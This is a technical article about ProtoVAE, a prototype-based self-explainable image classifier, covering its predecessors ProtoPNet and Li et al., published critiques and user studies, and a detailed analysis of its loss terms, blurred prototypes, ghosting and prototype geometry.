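# ProtoVAE: a self-explainable image classifier built on prototypes

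## Prototype classifiers and the problems ProtoVAE set out to fix

ProtoVAE is a neural network that classifies images and lets people see what its predictions are based on. It measures how close an image is to a small set of learned typical examples, called prototypes, and computes the predicted class from those measurements. A second network, the decoder, can turn each prototype back into a picture. Srishti Gautam, Ahcene Boubekki, Stine Hansen, Suaiba Amina Salahuddin, Robert Jenssen, Marina Höhne and Michael Kampffmeyer presented the method in *ProtoVAE* (2022) at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. All seven listed UiT The Arctic University of Norway as an affiliation, and Höhne also listed the Technical University of Berlin. The Research Council of Norway, through its research-based innovation centre Visual Intelligence, and the centre's partners funded part of the work. An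 unrelated 2023 method for unsupervised disentanglement, by Patil and others, has the same name.

Most image classifiers are black boxes. They use millions of learned numbers to turn pixels into a label, and people can't tell from those numbers why the model chose it. Post-hoc methods are separate from the classifier and explain its predictions after it has been trained. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. In a self-explainable model such as ProtoVAE, the explanation is part of how the model computes its prediction.

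The best-known case for self-explainable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a 2018 commentary by Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that appeared in a journal in 2019. Rudin argued that courts and hospitals should not rely on black boxes with explanations attached. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. An explanation can also reproduce the black box's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a score based only on those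 could produce the same pattern. For image classifiers, saliency maps show where the evidence lies but not how the network uses it. Rudin shows two maps of one dog photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and the evidence for this is good on tabular data. For example, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicts rearrest in Florida data about as well as COMPAS does. Rudin also argues that where many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This is a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields, but it doesn't guarantee one in any particular field. The case is harder to make for images. Rudin concedes that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability,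 and the commentary's main example there is ProtoPNet, a prototype network that Rudin helped design.

### From decoded prototypes to image patches

In an earlier design, *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), Li, Liu and colleagues from the same group joined a prototype layer to an autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. The space of these lists is called the latent space. In the experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the encoder reduced each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The fifteen prototypes were points in the same 40-dimensional space, so the decoder could turn them into images too. To score each digit, the classifier used only a weighted sum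 of the squared distances from the encoded image to the prototypes.

Besides classification error and reconstruction error, the training objective had two terms that tied prototypes $p_j$ to encoded images $f(x_i)$:

$$R_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i\|p_j-f(x_i)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j\|f(x_i)-p_j\|^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of prototypes and $n$ the number of images. $R_1$ is small when every prototype is close to a training image, which gives the decoder a good chance of producing a recognisable image. $R_2$ is small when every image is close to a prototype. The network reached 99.22% accuracy, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar size.

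MNIST is an easy test, however, and the decoder did not carry over to photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, reported that it failed to produce realistic prototypes for natural images. Their own network, ProtoPNet, therefore dropped the decoder and compared parts of images instead of whole ones. For a bird photograph, the prediction runs as follows:

1. A convolutional backbone turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each standing roughly for one patch.
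2. Each class has ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. The network measures the distance $d$ from every prototype to every patch vector and converts it into a similarity score, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, with $\epsilon$ a small constant. The score is high when $d$ is near zero and fades as $d$ grows.
3. For each prototype, only the best-matching patch counts.
4. A linear layer weights these best scores and adds them up into a total for each class.

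In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity score of 6.499 with a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 with a prototype of its wing. The user sees each prototype, the matching region of the new photograph and the score.

Training has three stages. The first trains the backbone and the prototypes together, using one loss term that pulls some patch of each image towards a prototype of its own class and another that pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class. The third retunes the linear layer and shrinks the weights that connect a prototype to classes other than its own. Developers can repeat the stages, so projection may happen every few epochs (passes through the training data).

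Projection makes each prototype equal to the code of a real training patch, so that patch can serve as its picture and no decoder is needed. Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a confident correct prediction unchanged as long as the prototypes do not move far. On CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same backbones. It was more accurate with two backbones, scoring 76.1% against 74.6% with VGG-16 and 78.0% against 75.1% with VGG-19.

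### What critics found in ProtoPNet

"This patch looks like that patch" explains something only if the network's measure of similarity matches the viewer's. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNets with three backbones on the bird dataset and tested whether patches the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa.

Their first experiment looked for patches that the network would match but a person would not. They took a correctly classified bird image, picked a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as the head, and computed faint noise that would move the match elsewhere. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach but still predicted the correct species. They tried this with the five most similar prototypes for each of 200 test images and counted the attack as a success if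 any of the five matches moved. It succeeded on 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on adversarial examples cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

In the other experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues applied JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen when data come from several sources. People barely notice the difference. The ResNet-34 version scored 82.14% on a test set compressed in the same way, but 46.12% on the original test images. It had evidently learned to use compression artefacts as a cue, and its displayed prototypes did not reveal this. Mixing compressed images into the training of all classes removed most of the accuracy gap and made the similarity scores steadier,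 though not fully stable.

The JPEG result is the more worrying of the two because an explanation should help a user catch hidden quirks in the data. Adversarial noise, as the authors acknowledge, fools nearly every neural network.

Critics have also questioned the region that ProtoPNet marks in the new photograph. The software stretches the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the image and draws a box around the highest values. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) notes that any smooth shading in the resulting heat map is probably an artefact of the stretching. A more serious problem is that, after many convolutional layers, each vector in the grid can depend on pixels far outside "its" patch. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by altering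 only pixels outside the box and checking whether the prototype's score drops or the box moves. Neither would happen if the box showed what mattered, but in one of the paper's illustrations the score falls by 75%. As a repair, the paper proposes training the network to give the same similarity map when everything outside the marked region is hidden. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) goes further and argues that no existing network of this type reliably ties its prototypes to object parts. Five of ProtoVAE's authors had worked on the same weakness in 2021, when they proposed prototypical relevance propagation as a finer way to map a similarity score back to pixels.

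*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations like these help users, in 19 studies of four explanation methods with 950 people recruited online. Shown one ProtoPNet prediction with its matched patches, participants accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. Though high, the second figure was the lowest of the four methods on birds. Asked to pick the correct prediction out of four from the explanations alone, participants succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with GradCAM, a post-hoc heat map, where guessing gives 25%. This suggests that self-explainable models are not automatically more useful. Participants' ratings of how similar the matched patches looked showed no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's scores (−0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other).

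*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE, arguing that people are unreliable when they grade vague qualities on a fine scale and that the study hid the similarity scores ProtoPNet uses. The first objection weakens the similarity ratings more than the four-way choice, which only asked participants to pick an answer. The second applies to both. Kim and colleagues had simplified the display because pilot participants struggled with the full version. They also acknowledge that 50 laypeople per study cannot replace experts at work.

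Researchers who build on ProtoPNet have mostly tried to improve it instead of disputing the findings. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) raised its accuracy by measuring angles between vectors instead of distances. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) lets a user remove a bad prototype within seconds while keeping accuracy steady, but acknowledges "standing concerns" about how interpretable these networks are. A 2025 review, *This looks like what?*, still lists the mismatch between computed and human similarity as unresolved. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) argues that the few top-scoring prototypes ProtoPNet displays may not be enough to determine its decision, because weaker matches that aren't displayed can change it. A user study with 120 participants in *DisParQ* (2026) tested PIP-Net, a later part-based network, and not ProtoPNet,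 so it does not update HIVE's figures.

### ProtoVAE's starting point

Gautam and colleagues objected instead that projection confines prototypes to patches found in the training set, that alternating between training stages hurts accuracy, and that ProtoPNet is prone to prototype collapse, in which several prototypes of a class end up at nearly the same point. They cite neither Hoffmann and colleagues nor HIVE. ProtoVAE compares whole images, so the problem of locating patches does not arise in the same form. The gap between latent and human similarity could well persist, because ProtoVAE uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula. Gautam and colleagues also built their code on ProtoPNet's official implementation.

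Their main change was to bring back the decoder, this time as part of a variational autoencoder, or VAE. A plain autoencoder has no rule for points in the latent space that lie far from every encoded image, and a prototype that drifts to such a point may decode into nonsense. A VAE reduces that risk in two ways. Its encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each image instead of a single point, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from a random draw around that mean, so neighbouring points come to decode into similar pictures. Its training loss also keeps the codes close to a chosen probability distribution:

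$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the error between the image $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. In the standard VAE, this term pulls all the codes into one bell-shaped cloud around the origin, while ProtoVAE uses a separate cloud around each prototype.

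The authors ask that a self-explainable model be transparent (people can view its prototypes, and the prediction uses them directly), diverse (the prototypes do not duplicate each other) and trustworthy (it matches its black-box counterpart in accuracy, and its explanations are stable and faithful). They then graded six models on these demands:

| Model | Transparent | Diverse | Trustworthy | Training |
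|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | partly | yes | yes | end-to-end |
| ProtoPNet | yes | no | no | alternating |
| TesNet | yes | yes | no | alternating |
| SITE | no | yes | yes | end-to-end |
| FLINT | partly | yes | no | end-to-end |
| ProtoVAE | yes | yes | yes | end-to-end |

"Partly" means that the model cannot produce images of its concepts, so the nearest training images stand in for them. SENN learns general concepts and behaves locally like a linear model. TesNet adds loss terms to ProtoPNet that keep prototypes apart. SITE generates new prototypes for every input, so it has no fixed set for a user to inspect. FLINT trains an interpreter alongside a separate predictor, and the interpreter only approximates the predictor.

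The ProtoVAE paper sets both the criteria and the grades, and only ProtoVAE meets every criterion. Some of the grades seem inconsistent with the rest of the paper. ProtoPNet gets full marks for transparency, yet the supplement describes it as imitating transparency by borrowing training images. SENN passes on trustworthiness, which the paper defines as including matching the black-box counterpart, but in the paper's test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, SENN reached 76.3% against the black box's 83.9%.

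More seriously, the paper omits Li and colleagues from both the table and its references. Their network already predicted from distances to prototypes that a decoder could turn into images, and it lost almost no accuracy on MNIST. ProtoVAE adds variational training to that design, along with a loss term that spreads out the prototypes within each class.

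## Transparency: how ProtoVAE predicts and what its prototypes show

Gautam and colleagues set two conditions for a transparent self-explainable model. It must use its concepts to do the task "without leveraging a complex black-box model", and people must be able to visualise the concepts in input space, which for an image classifier means as pictures. ProtoVAE's concepts are its prototypes. It relies on similarity scores and a linear classifier to meet the first condition, and on the decoder to meet the second.

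### From image to prediction

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 pixels. ProtoVAE processes it in five steps:

1. The encoder, which has four convolutional layers followed by two linear ones, turns the 784 pixel values into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, each a list of 256 numbers.
2. The model draws a random vector $z$ from the normal distribution with that mean and spread.
3. The decoder turns $z$ into a copy of the digit. Training uses the error in this copy, but the prediction does not depend on it.
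4. The model compares $z$ with all 50 prototypes, five for each digit, and gives each a similarity score.
5. A linear classifier multiplies the 50 scores by learned weights and adds them up separately for each class. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

For $\phi_{kj}$, the $j$-th prototype of class $k$, the score is

$$s(k,j)=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},\qquad d=\|z-\phi_{kj}\|$$

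This is ProtoPNet's formula applied to a whole image instead of a patch. Gautam and colleagues require only that $\epsilon$ lie between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon=0.0001$ as an illustration, the scores are:

| Squared distance $d^2$ | 0 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 9.21 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Almost all of the variation in the similarity score occurs close to the prototype. The constant $\epsilon$ sets the maximum score and has little effect farther away. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the maximum would be 4.61, but the score at $d^2=1$ would still be 0.68.

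Distances also tend to be large in a space with 256 dimensions. One term in the training loss pushes the spread towards 1 in every dimension. If the spread reached 1, a vector drawn around a prototype would on average lie at a squared distance of 256 from it and score about 0.004. Reconstruction pushes the spread down, because noise in $z$ makes the copy worse, so real distances are presumably smaller. Even so, a single score means little without the others for comparison.

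Because $z$ is random, the same image can get slightly different scores on two runs. The authors' script for drawing local explanation maps, *prp.py*, avoids this by comparing the mean $\mu$ with each prototype.

Anyone can check the arithmetic of the final step, but it involves many weights. Gautam and colleagues write that the similarity scores indicate each prototype's influence on the prediction. Strictly, the influence is the score times its weight. ProtoPNet's training shrinks the weights that connect a prototype to other classes, but ProtoVAE's loss has no such term, so a prototype of a 2 can count for or against any digit. This leaves 500 weights to check on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, which has ten prototypes per class. A user shown only the three closest prototypes, as in the paper's example figures, sees a small part of the sum.

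### What the decoded prototypes look like

The prototypes lie in the same space as $z$, so the decoder can turn them into images too. On MNIST, some prototypes of the digit 2 have a flat bottom line and others a rounded one. One prototype of the digit 4 has an extended bar, and so do the three training images closest to it. On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, Gautam and colleagues found both heeled and flat sandals among the prototypes.

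SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and many include digits next to the labelled one. ProtoPNet's prototypes are copies of training images, so they include these neighbours too. ProtoVAE's prototypes show only the digit that belongs to the class. The authors attribute this to the model's flexibility, but simply averaging the images of a class would have the same effect, since they share the labelled digit and differ in what stands beside it.

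On CIFAR-10 the pictures are much blurrier. The authors also tested the model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at 224 × 224 pixels. With 20 prototypes per class and a ResNet-18 encoder, it told men from women with 98.2% accuracy. The decoded faces differ recognisably in skin colour, hair and age, but their contours and backgrounds are blurred. One male prototype looked out of place, an oddity that the accuracy figure alone would not have shown. In the latent space, the authors found it among the codes of women's faces. They suggest that it may help with long-haired men, whom no other male prototype represents.

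### Why the pictures are blurred

Gautam and colleagues see the blur as a strength because they think a blurred prototype is close to the "true mean" of a subgroup, whereas a sharp training image shows only one member. A simpler explanation is that the decoder is too weak to reproduce detail. Three results in the paper's supplement help distinguish these explanations.

The first test varied the number of prototypes per class. On QuickDraw, a dataset of quick sketches, the prototypes of cats, dogs, frogs and grapes were sharper with 20 per class than with 3. On CIFAR-10 with 3 per class, the automobile prototypes are hard to recognize as cars, as the paper acknowledges. With 20, they show cars in several orientations. This fits the averaging explanation, because more prototypes divide a class into smaller and more uniform groups.

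They then kept the number of prototypes fixed and gave the reconstruction error more weight in training. As the weight rose from 0.1 to 100 on QuickDraw, the prototypes became sharper, and at 100 the cats had whiskers. CIFAR-10 prototypes also gained detail between 0.1 and 10. This suggests that blur depends on the reconstruction weight as well as on how varied a class is. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a heavier weight may also rearrange the latent space so that each prototype represents a less varied group of images.

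Reconstructions of individual test images give the most direct evidence that the encoder and decoder cause blur. Like the prototypes, they are less crisp on CIFAR-10 than on the other four datasets. Each one starts from a single photograph rather than the mean of a subgroup, so its blur must come from the encoder and decoder. The ProtoVAE paper concedes that the model's global explanations "can only be as good as the decoder" and suggests using more powerful generative models.

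The two accounts overlap because training minimises squared pixel error. When several images have nearly the same code, the picture with the lowest squared error is their pixel-by-pixel average. A blurred prototype can therefore be a real average of images with similar codes, but those images may not form a meaningful subgroup. The average may not look typical either. For example, averaging a car facing left with a car facing right gives a picture that doesn't look like either car.

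Sharper pictures may come with slightly lower accuracy. With a ResNet-18 encoder and a reconstruction weight of 10, ProtoVAE scored 91.2% on SVHN, compared with 92.2% in the standard ResNet-18 experiment. Gautam and colleagues recommend a higher reconstruction weight where clear explanations matter most, as in healthcare.

### Whether the picture matches the comparison

Even a sharp picture of a prototype might not show what the model compares, because the decoder that produces the picture isn't used to make predictions. Replacing the decoder with a worse one after training would change every explanation without changing any prediction. Joint training makes the decoder's pictures more likely to be faithful but doesn't guarantee that they are.

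Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, similarly object that autoencoders, including variational ones, map the latent space back to images only approximately. Their model, ProtoFlow, uses a normalizing flow, a network that can run exactly in reverse, so each decoded picture corresponds precisely to its point in latent space. The pictures can still be hard to interpret, and Carmichael and colleagues describe some of ProtoFlow's decoded CIFAR-10 prototypes as "bird/car-adjacent". They also point out that one picture of a blue jay doesn't tell the viewer whether the model responds to the colour, the shape or the texture of the feathers, and the same limitation applies to ProtoVAE.

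Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGMVAE*, tested ProtoVAE using its public code and default settings. On FashionMNIST, they did not get the clear variety of sandals that the original paper describes. The sandal prototypes were poorly drawn and looked like an average of sandals. They then grouped the MNIST digits into two classes, odd and even, with unequal numbers of each digit and 20 prototypes in all. Most of ProtoVAE's prototypes decoded into abstract shapes. Some pairs were close together in a two-dimensional map of the latent space but looked very different as images.

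For a numerical test, Blanchard and colleagues found the prototype closest to each image in latent space, decoded it and measured the mean squared pixel difference from the image. They compared the results with those of their own model, for which they used the prototype that the model rated most likely:

| Mean pixel difference | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoVAE | 0.0086 | 0.0076 | 0.0031 | 0.0042 |
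| ProtoGMVAE | 0.0041 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 | 0.0031 |

They conclude that ProtoVAE's latent space is disconnected from what images look like. The abstract shapes support this better than the table does, because the larger differences in the table could also reflect a lack of variety among the prototypes. If all the sandal prototypes look alike, an unusual sandal has no good match, however faithful the decoder is. The test also comes from the designers of a competing model.

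### Whether the prototypes do the work

ProtoVAE meets the first condition only if the condition covers just the steps after the encoder. The prototypes enter the calculation only after the encoder has turned pixels into $z$, and the encoder is a deep network as hard to read as any other. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023), which shares four authors with the ProtoVAE paper, later worded the condition more strictly, requiring that the task involve "solely human-interpretable concepts and operations". Taken literally, that rules out every model with a deep encoder, including the one proposed in the 2023 paper.

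If the encoder is exempt, the condition becomes very easy to meet. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, prove that ordinary convolutional classifiers already have the form of a self-explainable model. (Boubekki is also one of ProtoVAE's authors.) The proof covers networks in which the encoder outputs a grid of $R$ vectors $h_r$, average pooling takes their mean, and a linear layer scores class $j$ by multiplying that mean with a weight vector $c_j$. It makes no difference whether the averaging or the multiplication comes first:

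$$\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}h_r\Big)\cdot c_j=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(h_r\cdot c_j\big)$$

The right-hand side compares each position in the grid with $c_j$ using a dot product and averages the results. If we call $c_j$ a prototype and the dot product a similarity score, the network is a prototype classifier with one prototype per class. Many standard networks, including ResNet34, are prototype classifiers in this sense.

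So the sequence of encoder, similarity scores and simple sum does not distinguish ProtoVAE from the black boxes it is meant to improve on. An ordinary classifier could even partly meet the second condition by displaying the training images nearest to each $c_j$, as SENN and FLINT do for their concepts.

The built-in prototypes, however, represent the data poorly. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the cosine between each $c_j$ and the codes of its class, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The average was 0.48 on MNIST, 0.46 on STL-10 (a set of 96 × 96 colour photographs) and 0.51 on the bird dataset CUB-200. When they used the centre of each class's codes as its prototype instead, the averages rose to 0.88, 0.79 and 0.93. Ordinary training only has to put each class on the correct side of a boundary, so $c_j$ can point well away from the codes of the images it is meant to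 represent. The comparison did not include ProtoVAE. Its loss pulls the codes towards the prototypes, but whether it does so enough to make them representative would have to be measured.

### Prototypes that are closest to no image

Gautam and colleagues include such a measurement in their 2023 paper, which re-evaluates ProtoVAE, ProtoPNet and FLINT alongside their new method, KMEx. It covers MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, STL-10, QuickDraw and CelebA, with 20 prototypes per class on CelebA and five on the others. They changed ProtoPNet to compare whole images, which makes it more comparable with ProtoVAE but less like the original.

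The main text lists ResNet34 as the encoder for every model, but according to the appendix, ProtoVAE used it only on STL-10, QuickDraw and CelebA and kept its original small encoders on the other four datasets. The appendix explains that ProtoVAE failed to converge on some datasets with a larger encoder and a convolutional decoder.

Gautam and colleagues call a prototype ghosted if it is not the most similar prototype for any training image. With $K$ classes and $M$ prototypes per class, the ghosted share is

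$$1-\frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\text{prototype }(k,j)\text{ is the most similar one for some training image}\big]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A share of zero means that every prototype is the closest match for at least one image. Averaged over five runs, the shares were:

| Dataset | ProtoVAE's encoder | ProtoVAE | ProtoPNet |
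|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| FashionMNIST | small | 1.2% | 58.0% |
| SVHN | small | 1.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | small | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| STL-10 | ResNet34 | 64.2% | 22.1% |
| QuickDraw | ResNet34 | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| CelebA | ResNet34 | 33.5% | 69.5% |

On the first four datasets, ProtoVAE uses nearly all its prototypes, while ProtoPNet leaves many unused. On STL-10, about 32 of ProtoVAE's 50 prototypes are not the closest prototype to any image. ProtoPNet does much better on both STL-10 and QuickDraw. ProtoVAE has a ghosting problem on exactly the three datasets where it used ResNet34.

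The encoder is a plausible cause of the ghosting, but the data can't confirm it because STL-10 and CelebA also have larger images than the other datasets. QuickDraw would be a better test of the encoder's effect, since its sketches are as small and simple as MNIST digits. In the original paper, ProtoVAE performed well on QuickDraw with a small encoder, and it also trained successfully on it with ResNet-18. Neither experiment measured ghosting, so nobody has compared how much of it different encoders produce on the same dataset.

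Gautam and colleagues describe ghosted prototypes as ones that a model never uses for prediction. That is true of a classifier that uses only the nearest prototype, but a ghosted prototype can still affect ProtoVAE's predictions because the linear layer adds up the weighted scores of all the prototypes. Such a prototype is arguably worse for transparency than an unused one, because its decoded image may come from a point with few or no real images around it.

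The measure is also lenient. A single image is enough to keep a prototype from counting as ghosted, so a model can have a low ghosted share even when most of its prototypes represent very few images. In the odd-and-even experiment, Blanchard and colleagues counted how many test images lay closest to each of ProtoVAE's 20 prototypes and found that nearly all the images were closest to just a few of them.

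## Diversity: how the prototypes are trained and kept apart

Gautam and colleagues define a self-explainable model as diverse "if its concepts represent non-overlapping information in the latent space". In ProtoVAE, five prototypes of the digit 2 should therefore represent five different kinds of 2. The definition rules out duplicates but does not require the prototypes to cover the whole class. Five prototypes of different heeled sandals would satisfy it even if none represented flat sandals. Much of the later criticism of ProtoVAE concerns this difference between separation and coverage.

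The original paper's evidence for diversity is visual, and its clearest example is the lion class in QuickDraw. Five of ProtoPNet's ten lion prototypes use the same uninformative training image and the other five share another, whereas ProtoVAE's lion prototypes differ from each other.

### The three loss terms

ProtoVAE learns its encoder, decoder, prototypes and classifier together by minimising a sum of three terms:

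$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orth}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. Gautam and colleagues rely on it to keep the prototypes of different classes apart. The linear classifier has no built-in assignment of prototypes to classes, so it has to learn one from the labels.

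$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orth}}$ is there to keep the prototypes within a class apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orth}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\bar\Phi_k^{T}\bar\Phi_k-I_M\big\|_F^2$$

The columns of $\bar\Phi_k$ are the $M$ prototypes of class $k$ with their mean subtracted. The entries of $\bar\Phi_k^{T}\bar\Phi_k$ are the dot products of every pair of columns, and the loss is the sum of squared differences between these entries and those of the identity matrix. The loss would be zero if the columns were orthonormal, meaning that each had length 1 and was perpendicular to the others.

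$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}$ combines the reconstruction error with a KL term that ties each image to the prototypes of its own class $k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2+\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_{ij}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_i,\sigma_i)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\phi_{kj},I)\big)\Big],\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{s_i(k,j)}{\sum_{l}s_i(k,l)}$$

The Gaussian around each prototype has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The weight $w_{ij}$ is prototype $j$'s share of the image's similarity scores within the class. The KL divergence is half the squared distance between $\mu_i$ and the prototype, plus a term that depends only on $\sigma_i$, so minimising it draws codes and prototypes together. The last line of the supplement's derivation has a minus sign in front of the KL term, which would push codes away from their prototypes. The plus sign in the main paper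 is correct.

To see what the terms contribute, Gautam and colleagues retrained the model on MNIST without some of them, four times for each version:

| Version | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Full loss | 99.4% ± 0.1 |
| Without orthonormality | 99.2% ± 0.1 |
| Without KL | 58.8% ± 10.7 |
| Without both | 98.9% ± 0.1 |

Without the orthonormality term, the prototypes of each class collapsed to the centre of that class. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, or about 20 of the 10,000 test digits, so a model can classify well with almost no diversity among its prototypes.

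Gautam and colleagues attribute the drop to 58.8% to the missing KL term, but a model with neither term reached 98.9% (last row), so the KL term seems to matter mainly when the orthonormality term is present. This is possibly because orthonormality holds the prototypes of a class close together while, without the KL term, nothing draws the codes towards them. The similarity scores may then be too small and too alike for the classifier to learn from. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the large variation between runs suggests that training was unstable. The paper does not repeat the experiment on a harder dataset.

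### How far apart the prototypes can get

Let $v_1,\dots,v_M$ be the prototypes of one class after subtracting their mean. The orthonormality term pushes these vectors towards being orthonormal, but they can't be exactly so, because they sum to zero, while the sum of $M$ orthonormal vectors has squared length $M$. The ProtoVAE paper does not derive this limit.

The best they can do follows from the eigenvalues of their table of dot products. Because the vectors add up to zero, one eigenvalue is always 0. The loss for the class is the sum of $(\lambda-1)^2$ over all $M$ eigenvalues $\lambda$, so it is at least 1, and it equals 1 when all the other eigenvalues are 1. In that case

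$$v_i\cdot v_i=1-\frac1M,\qquad v_i\cdot v_j=-\frac1M,\qquad \|v_i-v_j\|^2=2\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)+\frac2M=2$$

Every pair of prototypes in a class is exactly $\sqrt2$ apart, so the prototypes form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three prototypes and a regular tetrahedron for four. They all lie within a distance of 1 from their mean, regardless of how many prototypes the class has or how widely its images spread.

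The paper's printed formula for the mean omits the division by $M$. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes the columns as the prototypes "minus their mean". *Pantypes* (Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2024), which built on ProtoVAE's public code, also describes the prototypes as "mean subtracted". Taken literally, the printed formula would allow exact orthonormality, with every pair of prototypes $\sqrt2$ apart, the same distance as with the true mean. But with five prototypes per class, it would also put the centre of every class within about 0.1 of the origin, leaving the classes little room to separate.

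A distance of $\sqrt2$ is small compared with the width of the clouds that the KL term places around the prototypes. If two clouds have centres $\sqrt2$ apart, 24% of random draws from one are closer to the other's centre. That is a lot of overlap for prototypes that are supposed to carry non-overlapping information.

The calculation shows that the orthonormality term has a fixed target that doesn't depend on how varied the class is. It doesn't prove that ProtoVAE's prototypes cover their classes badly. The encoder can shrink a class until it fits around its prototypes, and the KL term pushes it to do so. The decoder can also turn nearby points into quite different pictures, as it did with the flat-bottomed and rounded 2s. The prototypes may also fall short of the ideal simplex, because the other loss terms act on them too. In their 2023 re-evaluation, Gautam and colleagues gave orthonormality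 a weight of 0.1 and the KL term a weight of 100, except on MNIST, where the KL weight was 1.

### How the KL term divides images among prototypes

Blanchard and colleagues argue that the weights $w_{ij}$ can have a contradictory effect, because they multiply similarity by KL divergence, and when an image resembles a prototype, the similarity is high and the divergence is low. As stated, this objection is too broad. Mixture models routinely weight each component by how well it fits the data point, and the loss in Blanchard and colleagues' own model also multiplies each component's terms by its estimated probability. The issue is how quickly the weights fall with distance.

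Suppose an image's code lies at squared distances of 1 and 9 from the two prototypes of its class. ProtoVAE gives the prototypes weights of 0.87 and 0.13. In a true mixture of two equally common Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.02. ProtoVAE therefore gives the distant prototype about seven times the weight it would have in the mixture. The distant prototype also contributes more to the loss than the near one, since 0.13 × 9 is greater than 0.87 × 1.

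This makes the problem look worse than it is, because the weights themselves change during training. Moving the code towards the near prototype also raises that prototype's weight, which lowers the loss further. A fairer measure is how much the loss falls when each squared distance shrinks slightly. The table calls this the pull and gives each prototype's share of it, assuming that training takes the changing weights into account, as the printed loss implies:

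| Squared distances | ProtoVAE's weights | ProtoVAE's pull | Pull in a true mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0.87 and 0.13 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| 100 and 102 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.73 and 0.27 |

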